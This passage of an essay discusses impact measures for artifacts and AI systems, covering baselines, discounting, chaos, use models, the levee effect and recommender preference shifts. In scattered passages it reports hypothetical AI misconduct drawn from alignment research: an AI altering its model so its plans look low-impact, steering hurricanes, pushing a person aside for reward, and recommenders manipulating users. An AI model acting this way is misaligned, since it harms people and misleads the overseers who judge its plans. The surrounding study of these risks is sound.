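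A designer can also estimate the average by sampling. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing online as Vika, 2020) suggested picking a random number N, simulating both worlds for N steps and comparing the results. If the designer picks each N with probability (1 − γ)γ^N, the average of many comparisons approaches the average over all years. Sampling makes the method practical for a slow simulator, but it could easily miss a rare disaster.

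### Wear, failure and missing maintenance

Lindner and colleagues object to simulations in which the agent does nothing after its current action. If the agent jumps, the simulation includes the jump but not the landing, so the agent is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. They recommend simulating more realistic behavior, such as the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions).

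The assumption is correct for an artifact's designer, but the rollout still has to include the maintenance the artifact will actually get.

The barrier's flood probability of 0.01 assumes that it keeps working. Suppose instead that nobody maintains it, and that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that it fails for good. The chance that it still stands after t years is 0.99^t. A household's chance of flooding in year t is then

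0.01 · 0.99^t + 0.1 · (1 − 0.99^t)

By year 40 this has risen to about 0.04. If 2,000 households still live on the plain, their expected loss is about 80 a year, compared with 20 behind a barrier in good condition and 15 with no barrier. The barrier starts to increase yearly losses after about 10 years instead of 26. Some families would leave after a failure, so the forecast also needs assumptions about how people respond.

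Researchers have also asked that an impact measure be "shutdown-safe", meaning that it should penalize any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent halfway through, even if the plan would have little impact when completed.

This requirement is in tension with the objection about the jump. A simulation that always lets the agent finish hides the danger of an interruption, but one that always stops the agent at once makes ordinary plans look dangerous. For an artifact, the designer could simulate both the expected maintenance and the loss of each thing the artifact depends on, such as its power supply, its crew or the company that hosts its software, and weight each interruption by its probability. A gate that stays safely open when the power fails would then score better than one that jams shut and floods a village.

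The order of construction matters too. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an AI that has built most of a nuclear power plant but not its safety features. The plant will soon start up and release radiation unless the AI continues building. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI may have no reason to add the missing features, just as the agent that left the front door open had no reason to close it. A shutdown-safe measure would have penalised this plan earlier and favoured building the safety features first.

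### How the horizon and the discount decide the verdict

Even with a perfect forecast, the designer has to decide how many years to count. The barrier reduces expected losses at first, but the yearly difference reaches zero when 0.35t = 9, after 25.7 years. The running total takes longer to turn because the barrier has built up savings by then. If growth continues at the same rate, the total after T years is

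−9T + 0.175T²

which returns to zero after 51.4 years.

| Horizon in years | Difference in the final year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.5 | −72.5 |
| 25.7 | 0 | −115.7 |
| 40 | 5 | −80 |
| 51.4 | 9 | 0 |
| 80 | 19 | 400 |

The barrier does harm in year 40, but its total effect over the first 40 years is good, so a designer's conclusion depends on which of these they measure. The designer could also favour the barrier by choosing a horizon of 50 years, a round number that falls just before the total effect becomes harmful. Some rules for physical projects fix the period in advance.

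With no horizon and no discount, the total is infinite. A better design whose harm also grew for ever would have an infinite total too, so the designer couldn't compare them. A discount solves this. Over an unlimited horizon, the discounted total is

−9 / (1 − γ) + 0.35γ / (1 − γ)²

The discounted sum of the yearly differences is zero when γ = 9/9.35, or about 0.963, so that each year counts for 3.7 per cent less than the previous one. The early savings outweigh the later harm only if γ is lower than this. Because the yearly difference grows linearly, the average delay at this value of γ, γ/(1 − γ) = 25.7 years, is the same as the time at which the difference crosses zero.

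The result also depends on the growth forecast. If the number of households in both worlds stops changing after year 40, the yearly difference stays at 5, the undiscounted total returns to zero after 56 years, and the critical discount factor rises to about 0.977. With γ at 0.97, the barrier is therefore harmful if growth continues and beneficial if it stops.

A discount also gives less weight to events that will matter as much to future people as present events do to people now. At 0.963 a year, a flood in year 100 counts for about 2 per cent of one when the barrier opens. A barrier's effects can outlast it, because its collapse can still leave thousands of people living on a flood plain. If the designer discounts because the barrier may no longer exist by then, it would be clearer to simulate the failure itself and discount separately for any other reason.

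### When every act changes everything

Following effects far into the future creates a different problem, because almost any action eventually changes almost everything. RealClimate, a blog about climate science, describes how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in a simple computer model of heat moving through a fluid. Two runs whose starting values differed only in the last decimal place soon diverged exponentially. If a gap doubled every two days, it would grow about 33,000-fold in a month and a billion-fold in two months.

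If we measure physical change literally, building a barrier or planting a tree could have an enormous effect on next year's weather. Lindner and colleagues explain that an agent penalized for such effects will do nothing if the penalty weight is high, because even moving changes too much. The agent can act if the weight is low, but then the penalty no longer separates real damage from chaotic change. Better forecasting makes this worse, because the agent can predict more of the consequences of moving.

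They add that chaos matters less if it affects only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because an agent can do most jobs without such actions. This distinction helps little with artifacts. Every wall displaces air and water, so a designer who measured physical change would give all the candidate barriers roughly the same huge penalty and learn nothing about which to build.

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes a case in which an AI has to cool a data centre. It could cool the building normally or start an ice age, and both would move nearly every air molecule on Earth. An impact penalty has to distinguish between these options without forcing the AI to do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several ways to do this.

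### Twenty billion questions

One way is to ignore fine detail, as in their "twenty billion questions" proposal. Two worlds count as the same if they give the same answers to every question. The AI then estimates how likely each set of answers is with and without itself, and its impact is the largest difference between the two probabilities:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | on) − P(V_w | off)|

where V_w is the list of answers in world w. Nobody has to measure the facts or define them perfectly. They only have to be so varied that an AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of them. Even 300 yes-or-no facts would divide the possible worlds into about 10^90 groups. The designer has to leave out facts that obviously depend on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but can keep the electricity use of the whole country.

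This formula can catch an AI that forces the world into one predictable outcome, but it can miss an artifact that moves a town from one uncertain future to another. Suppose that without the barrier there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and that with it there are 1,000 entirely different ones, also equally likely. No single probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001, even though the barrier has replaced every possible future. Adding up the sizes of the changes would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein leave room for other versions of the formula.

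The choice of facts is harder to fix. Even a sensible-sounding fact, such as the total number of hurricanes, can miss an attack. In another case from *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, an AI steers hurricanes towards industrial countries, without changing the total, to stop those countries from emitting the gases that warm its data centre. A separate fact for every hurricane would catch the attack, but it would also bring back the chaos.

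Size doesn't determine which facts matter either, as the planetary-orbit example showed. Discounting future effects would make a shift in the orbits a billion years from now negligible, but it would also reduce the weight given to harms only two centuries away. At an annual discount factor of 0.963, a harm in year 200 counts for about 0.05 per cent of an immediate one.

A penalty for changing the coarse facts can also encourage a system to control them. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* warned that an AI might fill the world with tiny machines to cancel its butterfly effects and keep the chosen facts as they would have been without it. A wall can't counteract its own effects, but a program that manages river gates could hold the measured water levels steady by diverting water to places that nobody measures.

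### Traces and importance

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest defining low impact as being hard to detect. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving trace probably changed very little. To measure detectability, the researchers imagine an ideal reasoner who must judge whether the AI was switched on, using a random sample of all the data about the world perhaps 50 years later. The lower the AI's impact, the larger the sample must be before one answer is, on average, ten times better supported than the other. An AI that rebuilt the planet would show up in a tiny sample, while detecting one that made a few paperclips might take nearly all the data.

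The visibility of an artifact's effects can be a poor guide to their importance. A stone monument in a desert could remain obvious for a thousand years and affect hardly anyone. A drug that raised the risk of a fatal heart attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 would kill 1,000 extra people if 10 million took it. But a random 1 per cent of their medical records would contain about 110 deaths instead of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

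The method works better for effects that an artifact is not supposed to have. Nobody could make a flood barrier undetectable, but a designer could ask how much data on fish stocks 100 kilometres downstream would be needed to detect the barrier. An effect that is hard to detect could still matter a great deal to the few people who depend on those fish.

### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

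Armstrong and Levinstein's other answer is to compare what a forecaster could predict. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, because many other small events could have swung such a close election.

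In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong recommends estimating the probability of each outcome with and without the artifact before subtracting one from the other. Suppose that a storm will hit one of 100 equally exposed towns, and that building the barrier disturbs the weather enough to change which one. Each town has a 1 per cent chance of being hit whether or not the barrier is built, so every difference is zero. If the designer instead simulated one history with the barrier and one without, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the storm hit different towns, and the barrier would appear to have moved a disaster.

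*Causation Beyond Manipulation* may help explain why this works. It argues against reading the butterfly effect as a claim that a flap of wings changes the probability of a storm. If that's right, a particular storm can depend on the flap even though the flap doesn't change the storm's probability, and a comparison of probabilities correctly leaves out the flap.

But the answer depends on what the forecaster knows. If an AI can tell that serving a voter apricots will make Alice win and serving biscuits will make Bob win, its choice of breakfast determines whether the probability of Alice's victory is 0 or 1. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* considers a voter who would eat apricots by default but would prefer biscuits. Most impact penalties lead the AI to serve apricots. The post argues that the AI probably shouldn't be free to serve biscuits, because an AI that could decide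 many close calls would have too much influence over the world. In a variation, only the AI can make the special breakfast that would change the result. Serving the ordinary one then seems more clearly right, which suggests that apricots may be right in the first case too.

This kind of foresight has limits. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, points out that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that starts with even a little uncertainty. A very capable AI might predict the result of next week's election and still be unable to say which town a storm will hit in 30 years.

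Small effects are easier to foresee when an artifact exists in many copies. One breakfast might push a voter either way, but if an app makes each of its 10 million users 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote for Alice, she gains 10,000 votes on average. The forecaster doesn't need to know how any particular person will vote, so comparing probabilities should reveal the effect.

### Do unforeseeable effects cancel?

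In an example from Naiff and Goel that reaches further into the future, someone lifts a finger, the weather changes slightly, and a couple conceives a child a few seconds later than they otherwise would have. A different person is born, with different descendants. Philosophers call our inability to foresee such consequences cluelessness. Naiff and Goel cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who examined whether it makes good decisions impossible.

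Greaves argues that in simple cases the unknown effects cancel. Lifting the finger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but keeping it still is just as likely to, so neither possibility is a reason to lift it or keep it still. The same reasoning applies in the case of the 100 towns. The designer of a barrier can therefore ignore the chance that building it will change which children are born in Peru.

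Other effects are harder to dismiss because there are specific reasons to expect both benefits and harms. Engineers might learn from a successful barrier how to protect other towns, or other towns might see its success as a reason to build on dangerous land. These possibilities are not symmetrical, and the designer may have no good way to weigh them. If their combined effect in year 40 could be anything from 20 units better to 20 units worse, it could easily outweigh the 5 units of extra loss on the plain.

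Some reply that the designer should still make a best guess, which ought to do better than chance. Critics answer that the guess leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of, so it might get even the direction of the effects wrong. The impact penalty doesn't resolve this dispute. A designer can leave out effects for which the evidence is the same in both worlds, but setting the rest to zero because they are "unpredictable" is also a guess.

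### What the model leaves out

All these methods use the designer's own model of the world, so they can't penalize effects on anything the model leaves out. If the model of the river has no silt in it, the silt never differs between the two simulations, and the penalty for losing it is zero. Running the simulation for longer won't help. Chlorofluorocarbons went into refrigerators around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic gases, and chemists didn't warn that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. A 1930 model without that chemistry would not have predicted this harm, however far ahead it was run.

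Naiff and Goel consider following effects down long causal chains as important as choosing the baseline and the deviation measure, but they found little research on it. They also warn that an AI has a reason to change its model so that its plans appear to have little impact. A human designer could do something similar without changing any numbers, by deciding not to study the fisheries downstream.

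Even a model with the right parts can be sensitive to small errors. If a household behind the barrier has a 0.02 chance of flooding each year instead of 0.01, the barrier starts to increase yearly losses after 9.7 years instead of 25.7. If the chance is 0.005, that takes 84 years.

Averaging over a range of probabilities can deal with uncertainty about a number in a model, but it may not help when the model's equations are wrong. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that a forecaster with a perfect model can handle chaos by giving probabilities instead of a single prediction. But if a nonlinear model differs even slightly in structure from the real system, those probabilities may be a poor guide to decisions. When a designer compares two worlds using the same faulty model, some of the errors may cancel, but there is no guarantee that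 they will.

Better AI forecasters might find some of the missing parts, but their long-range skill is hard to test because nobody can score a 2026 system's forecast for 2066 until that year. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing a trading AI on historical data and on deliberately extreme inputs. An evaluator could similarly ask an AI to predict what happened to towns behind barriers built in the 1960s, but if its training data included later accounts of those towns, its answers might come from those accounts rather than from forecasting skill.

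It would also take a long time to estimate the yearly probability of a flood from the barrier's own record. If the probability is 0.01, there is a 67 per cent chance that the plain stays dry for the first 40 years. If it is 0.02, the chance is still 45 per cent, so four decades without a flood would be weak evidence about which figure was right.

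## Predicting what people will do with the artifact

A designer could model the river perfectly and still overlook what people will do with the design. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a hypothetical successor to the language model GPT-3, for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as requested. Wentworth puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. Nobody thought to ask GPT-N about this, though it would have confirmed the danger if asked.

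Some people hope to make AI safer by limiting it to reversible actions. Wentworth replies that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that shares none can do very little.

Wentworth also argues that safety can't depend on users asking the right questions. People don't fully understand what they want, and they can't work out all the consequences of a large change. They can mostly use a table saw safely because its dangers are obvious, but a design too complicated for a person to have produced may have dangers that nobody would notice. Some table saws stop when the blade touches skin, so the designer solves once a problem that users of an ordinary saw have to avoid every time.

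Having many users makes this worse. Suppose a million people own a device, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of making a disastrous mistake with it. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 63 per cent, even though each owner is extremely reliable.

One commenter found Wentworth's argument too strong, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and could continue towards zero. If the expected number of disasters starts at one a year and falls by 10 per cent annually, the expected total will never exceed ten. That total would be acceptable for a power tool but not for a bomb. People also learn from accidents only after some have happened.

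Another commenter objected that the story is about misuse, not misalignment. The AI gave its user what the user wanted, and the danger came from giving everyone access to a powerful technology, so the remedy would be to restrict access to the AI. One reply was that restricting access is necessary but not sufficient, because even a small, well-meaning group might release the plans without thinking to ask about bombs. A third proposal was an AI that keeps talking to the user until the user clearly understands and approves of the consequences for society. This would probably have revealed the danger, but one informed user can't consent on everyone else's behalf.

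The dispute over misuse matters for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change the no-release comparison, because the bombs exist only in the world where the plans were released. An impact measure will count them only if somebody in the rollout builds one.

### Five use models

A use model is the set of assumptions about how people will use, adapt to, alter or misuse an artifact. The designer has to choose one before simulating anything. Five common choices lead the designer to very different conclusions about the flood barrier in year 40 and about Wentworth's generator.

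| Use model | Barrier: change in yearly loss | Fusion generator |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour frozen as today | −9 (100 households in both worlds) | No effect, because nobody builds one |
| Intended use | −13.5 (150 households in both worlds) | Cheap power |
| Predicted response | +5 (2,000 households against 150) | Cheap power and some bombs, weighted by probability |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | +25 (someone props open a gate) | Bombs, if a competent reviewer would have thought of them |
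| Worst case | +1,850 (a flood comes that year) | Bombs |

A prediction that assumes people will keep behaving as they do now misses any harm that depends on them changing their habits. It also misses benefits, since a new device is useless if nobody changes anything in order to use it.

A designer who models only the intended use can exclude side effects from the forecast by stating a narrow purpose. A builder could state that the barrier is for existing residents and their natural successors, and the forecast would then omit everyone who arrives later. Similarly, a note on the plans saying "for power generation only" would exclude the bombs from the forecast but wouldn't prevent anyone from making them.

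A predicted response is the best choice for ordinary behaviour because it weights each possibility by its probability. It can still allow rare, deliberate misuse if the forecaster underestimates the probability or the harm. For example, a misuse with a one in 10,000 chance adds 0.1 to the expected loss if the forecaster estimates the harm at 1,000 units, but it should add 100 if the actual harm is a million units.

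A designer can plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse without knowing its precise probability. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the barrier had a movable gate, its designer might foresee boat owners propping the gate open. If that doubled the flood probability to 0.02, the 2,000 households would lose 40 a year, 25 more than the plain would lose without the barrier.

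The EU recently used similar wording for a ban. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), published in July, the AI Act was set to prohibit AI systems that produce certain kinds of abusive sexual imagery from 2 December 2026. The ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by stating a harmless purpose, but isn't responsible for every freak result. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include assessing foreseeable misuse, start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that serve as safety components in products under existing EU safety law, according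 to a European Parliament summary.

It is unclear whose foresight should count when an AI produces the design. Wentworth didn't foresee the bomb, and perhaps few users would have, but GPT-N could have identified it immediately. A sensible standard would include any misuse the designing system could find if asked to look. This standard would become stricter as AI systems improve.

A worst-case model rules out the bomb but also almost everything else. In a flood year, the plain behind the barrier loses 2,000 units and the undefended plain loses 150, so under this model the barrier looks like a catastrophe however rarely it fails. One of Wentworth's commenters pointed out that even a knife isn't inherently safe. For severe misuse, it may be better to agree on a fixed list of scenarios, much as regulators of buried nuclear waste specify what to assume about people who might drill into it.

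### Separating the direct effect from the effect through people

The barrier changes flood losses by holding back water and by attracting people. To separate these effects, the designer can first keep the population at 150, its year-40 level without the barrier:

direct effect = 150 × (0.01 − 0.1) = −13.5

The designer then adds the 1,850 households that the barrier attracts, each with a flood probability of 0.01:

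effect through settlement = 1,850 × 0.01 = +18.5

Together they give the familiar total of +5. The barrier works very well as engineering, but people's response to it more than cancels the benefit.

The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. If the designer adds the newcomers first, on an undefended plain, they increase the loss by 1,850 × 0.1 = 185. The barrier then reduces the loss for all 2,000 households by 180. The total is still +5, but each part is about ten times as large, because the barrier's benefit depends on how many people live behind it. Calculating the barrier's effect first, with the population held at 150, seems more informative, since the newcomers would not have come to an undefended plain.

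With real data, this separation can be impossible. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) splits the effect of traffic density on another variable in a safety model between two causal routes, and finds that almost all of it runs along one of them. Observations alone can support such a split if, among other conditions, the routes being isolated don't share their first causal step with the others. The barrier's two routes may well share a first step, lower flood risk, which reduces losses directly but also attracts the families who later suffer losses. The calculation above can separate the routes only because the example supplies the equations.

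### How strongly people respond to flood protection

Researchers call this response the levee effect. Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees in the United States raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent compared with unprotected areas. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

That is a large response, but far smaller than the one in the barrier example. If the barrier increased the plain's growth by 50 per cent, the plain would gain 75 households in 40 years instead of 50. With 175 households, expected losses would be 1.75 a year, compared with 15 on the undefended plain. The barrier increases expected losses only if more than 1,500 households end up living on the plain, ten times the number who would live there without it. Evidence that levees attract building is therefore not enough to show that they increase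 losses, which also depend on how much protection the levees give, how people prepare, and how bad the remaining floods are.

Global studies find the same direction of change. *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared regions between 2000 and 2020. Economic output per unit of area grew 4.51 times as much where defences could withstand at least a once-in-100-years flood as where they couldn't withstand a once-in-10-years flood. The paper attributes this difference to the levee effect, but the comparison can't easily rule out the reverse explanation, that fast-growing regions can afford better defences.

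Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. Over the past four decades, land behind levees urbanized substantially faster than unprotected land. Levees shielded many people, but population growth largely cancelled the benefit, so about as many people are affected by floods despite levees as in earlier decades without them. The levees also worsened flooding along unprotected stretches of river, an effect that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to move.

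Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the related "safe development paradox", in which protection increases risk by making people feel safe. They judged that 69.6 per cent of the studies gave conclusive evidence for one of these effects, and only 5.4 per cent reported that it was absent or mitigated. But researchers may prefer to study places where they expect to find these effects, so these figures don't measure how often levees increase risk. The reviewers also note that 42.9 per cent of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were exposed, and argue that growth behind a levee can't confirm the effect without evidence about preparedness and people's perception of risk.

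*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where different levels of protection have existed side by side since the 1960s. Population density had grown more where protection was higher. In the 2017 flood, death rates were lower in the areas with less protection. This is consistent with better-protected people preparing less, but with only four areas, other differences between them could also explain the result.

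People also respond to what they expect the authorities to do later. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied US neighbourhoods over eight decades following the Flood Control Act of 1936. House values rose in protected areas, by about 15 per cent in 1960 in one analysis, but whether population density rose or fell depended on the statistical method. They included neighbourhoods that had similar physical flood risk but lay on opposite sides of the official levee boundary, which helps to separate the effect of information about protection from the effect of the land's height.

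In a simulation, a government built levees over several decades. If it could commit to a long-term plan, it built some levees and let them gradually wear out, because announcing future upkeep would draw more people onto the floodplain. If it couldn't commit, it built a much larger system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain. A designer who leaves can't make that commitment for the water authority, so the use model for the barrier has to include what families will believe about repairs.

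Even a temporary levee had lasting effects in the simulation. People who moved in while it worked faced costs if they moved out again, and prices stayed high after the protection ended. White households gained at first but were worse off from the third to the seventh decade.

No single growth rate is likely to suit every barrier. In the preprint *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025) simulated how individual households react to flood risk. Population growth and levee failure strongly affected the size of the levee effect in a simple, idealized setting, but in a more realistic coastal city, household behaviour, such as risk aversion, mattered more. They remark that infrastructure planning tends not to account for people's responses at all.

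### Removing the incentive to work through people

Some research on agents formally analyses how a system can have effects through people. Designers mostly worry that an artifact will change people's behaviour by accident, but agent researchers also worry that a system will change people because doing so helps it reach its goal.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. A system that recommends articles can earn more clicks by making its users more predictable, and its designers can't fix this simply by rewarding the right beliefs, because they would have to decide which beliefs are right.

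The researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward. To remove the incentive, they calculate the reward as though the action had no effect on the delicate variable:

path-specific score of action a = U(a, Z under the default action)

Here U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part of the world. The agent still takes account of Z, but it gets no credit for changing Z.

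In a small demonstration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there, so pushing has no benefit and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The method stops the agent from moving the person to get the reward, but doesn't make it protect the person from falling in.

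Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who received good recommendations became more active, and the researchers assumed that every user became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy or changing how fast users' loyalty grew.

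But the drift continued, even with random recommendations. Accurate ones caused more drift because they showed users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that ordinary, unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove stability.

This limitation is decisive for the barrier. Settlement on the plain is unstable because any barrier that works will attract people. Under the withdrawal baseline, the designer gains 0.09 for every household on the plain and so has a reason to advertise. A path-specific score would hold the population at 150 households and give 13.5 however many came. This would remove the reason to advertise, but it would give the designer no reason to choose a design that attracts fewer people.

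The researchers describe three ways to estimate the default, which closely match the baselines for artifacts. The simplest is to fix Z at its present value, which for the barrier means 100 households and a reward of 9. A designer can also forecast how Z tends to change on its own, or simulate it under a trusted default policy. For the barrier, both would give about 150 households. The default policy is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulator because experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step.

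Later work has applied the same reasoning to a system's future. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to consider only its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who supplies the foresight by judging each action. The paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to control the next state but none after it, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state. Similarly, a reviewer could approve or reject an artifact's finished design, and the designer wouldn't be rewarded for anything that happened later, including a crowded plain. The reviewer would still have to predict whether the artifact would draw a crowd.

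### Penalizing shifts in what people want

If people change even when nobody has an incentive to change them, the designer can forecast the change and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a recommender goes into use, which makes their method unusually relevant to artifacts whose designer will be gone.

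The researchers first train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers users' preferences and predicts how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", changes that they consider unlikely to be harmful. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender. The first closely resembles the starting-state baseline, and the second closely resembles the no-release baseline.

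They don't measure the distance between preferences directly. Instead, they ask how much the user would have valued the same items with safe preferences:

deviation = sum over time of (value to the user as changed − value to the user as they would safely have been)

If a recommender persuades someone to love items they would otherwise have found worthless, the deviation is large. The penalized recommender maximizes the equally weighted sum of the chosen items' value to three versions of the user: as changed by the recommender, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with random recommendations.

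The researchers tested this with simulated users so they could compare inferred preferences with the true ones. The simulated users were more predictable in some regions of preference space, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. A "myopic" recommender optimized only for the next choice, while a long-term one used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction.

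| Recommender | Value to users as changed | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender performed best when judged by the preferences it had created and worst by every other standard. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent but prevented the most extreme shifts in preferences.

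These figures come from recommenders that trained on the simulated users. A real designer would have only the learned model. When the researchers trained and evaluated the long-term recommender with that model, it still correctly ranked the penalized version above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized version's sum at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36, so a designer who approved anything above 5 would have approved the harmful version.

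Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded, and real users are more complicated than simulated ones. Their method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Because nobody can list every harmless change, the penalty will sometimes apply to good ones, such as a user discovering a new interest.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns the idea into a budget for how much a system may change people's preferences. It compares expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, then limits both the largest shift in a single step and the total influence over a period. The limit on the total catches small shifts that add up, as the route-finding program's updates did. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

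### When users push back

People can also reduce an artifact's influence on them. In the model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 to 1, and a user who never adjusts their behaviour ends up at

η · x₀ + (1 − η) · u₀

where x₀ is the user's innate opinion, u₀ is the opinion that the system promotes, and η is the weight of the innate opinion. If a neutral user with η at 0.7 keeps seeing content at 1, their opinion settles at 0.3. If they gradually use the service less, their opinion returns to 0, though eventually they stop using it altogether. A user can also adjust their clicking to keep the drift below a chosen limit, such as 0.1, and still enjoy some of the content.

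*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) extends this approach to users who also influence one another, and identifies conditions under which a user prefers to adapt even though they consume less. A use model that treated these users' behaviour as fixed would overestimate the system's influence. Similarly, a use model for a flood barrier would overestimate the barrier's influence if it ignored residents who buy insurance or raise their houses.

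When people change their behaviour in response to an artifact, other software can respond to that change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a content-moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommendation algorithm learned from their new behaviour. The platform became more engaging, and this change outlasted the campaign. A forecast based only on the users would have predicted a temporary effect. If an artifact will be released among learning systems, its use model has to include them too.

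### Designs that lock people out

A designer penalized for people's reactions can lower the penalty by preventing those reactions. Krakovna has observed that an inaction baseline, which compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing, doesn't lead the agent to interfere with other people's independent actions but can lead it to interfere with their reactions. The baseline world contains no reactions to the agent, so every reaction increases the difference between the two worlds.

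Using the stepwise baseline with rollouts partly solves this problem for agents. The agent is penalized for expected reactions when it acts, but those reactions then become part of its baseline, so it has no reason to suppress them later. Krakovna thought it was good for an agent to prefer actions that lead people to change less in response. The opposing worry was that a capable agent might choose plans that restrict people as tightly as possible from the start.

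An artifact's designer faces that temptation because the whole penalty applies at release. A legal covenant against building, like the offsetting design discussed with the baselines, could keep the plain at 150 households. The yearly loss would then be 13.5 lower than without the barrier, rather than 5 higher. By this measure the covenant is an excellent design feature, even though it would keep 1,850 households from settling there.

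Locked devices raise a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 people own a medical pump, 10 of them would alter it dangerously, and 500 would repair it when it broke. A sealed case prevents both. Under the no-release baseline, the dangerous alterations count against the open pump, but the lost repairs don't count against the sealed one, because a world without the pump contains no repairs. A designer who counts only harm will therefore tend to find the sealed case safer. The lost repairs count only if the task reward covers the years of use they would have added, or if the measure covers what owners are able to do, as measures of human power can.

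A designer can often influence reactions without preventing them. In the comments on his scenario, Wentworth tells a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel was then put on the landing-gear lever. Pilots could still retract the gear, but they were less likely to do it by accident.

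The barrier could similarly include a flood-warning system. If warnings gave residents time to move their belongings and cut the loss per flooded household by a quarter, the 2,000 households would lose 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 15 a year, the same as on the undefended plain, without anyone having to stay away. Fusinato and colleagues also name preparedness and risk awareness among the factors that can reduce the levee effect. But warnings work only if people pay attention to them, and many may stop doing so after 40 dry years.

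### Whether freely chosen harms should count

There is a case for leaving out harms that result from other people's free choices. The families on the plain decided to move there, and a person who builds a bomb is more responsible for it than the person who designed the generator. If makers had to answer for everything people did with their products, they could not sell even ordinary tools such as knives. Excluding these harms would also remove the incentive to lock people out.

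An impact measure is meant to predict what a release will change, not to assign blame. Excluding every effect that passes through a human decision would leave out nearly everything that matters about a drug, an app or a published design. It would also let a designer avoid a penalty by adding a button that somebody was almost certain to press.

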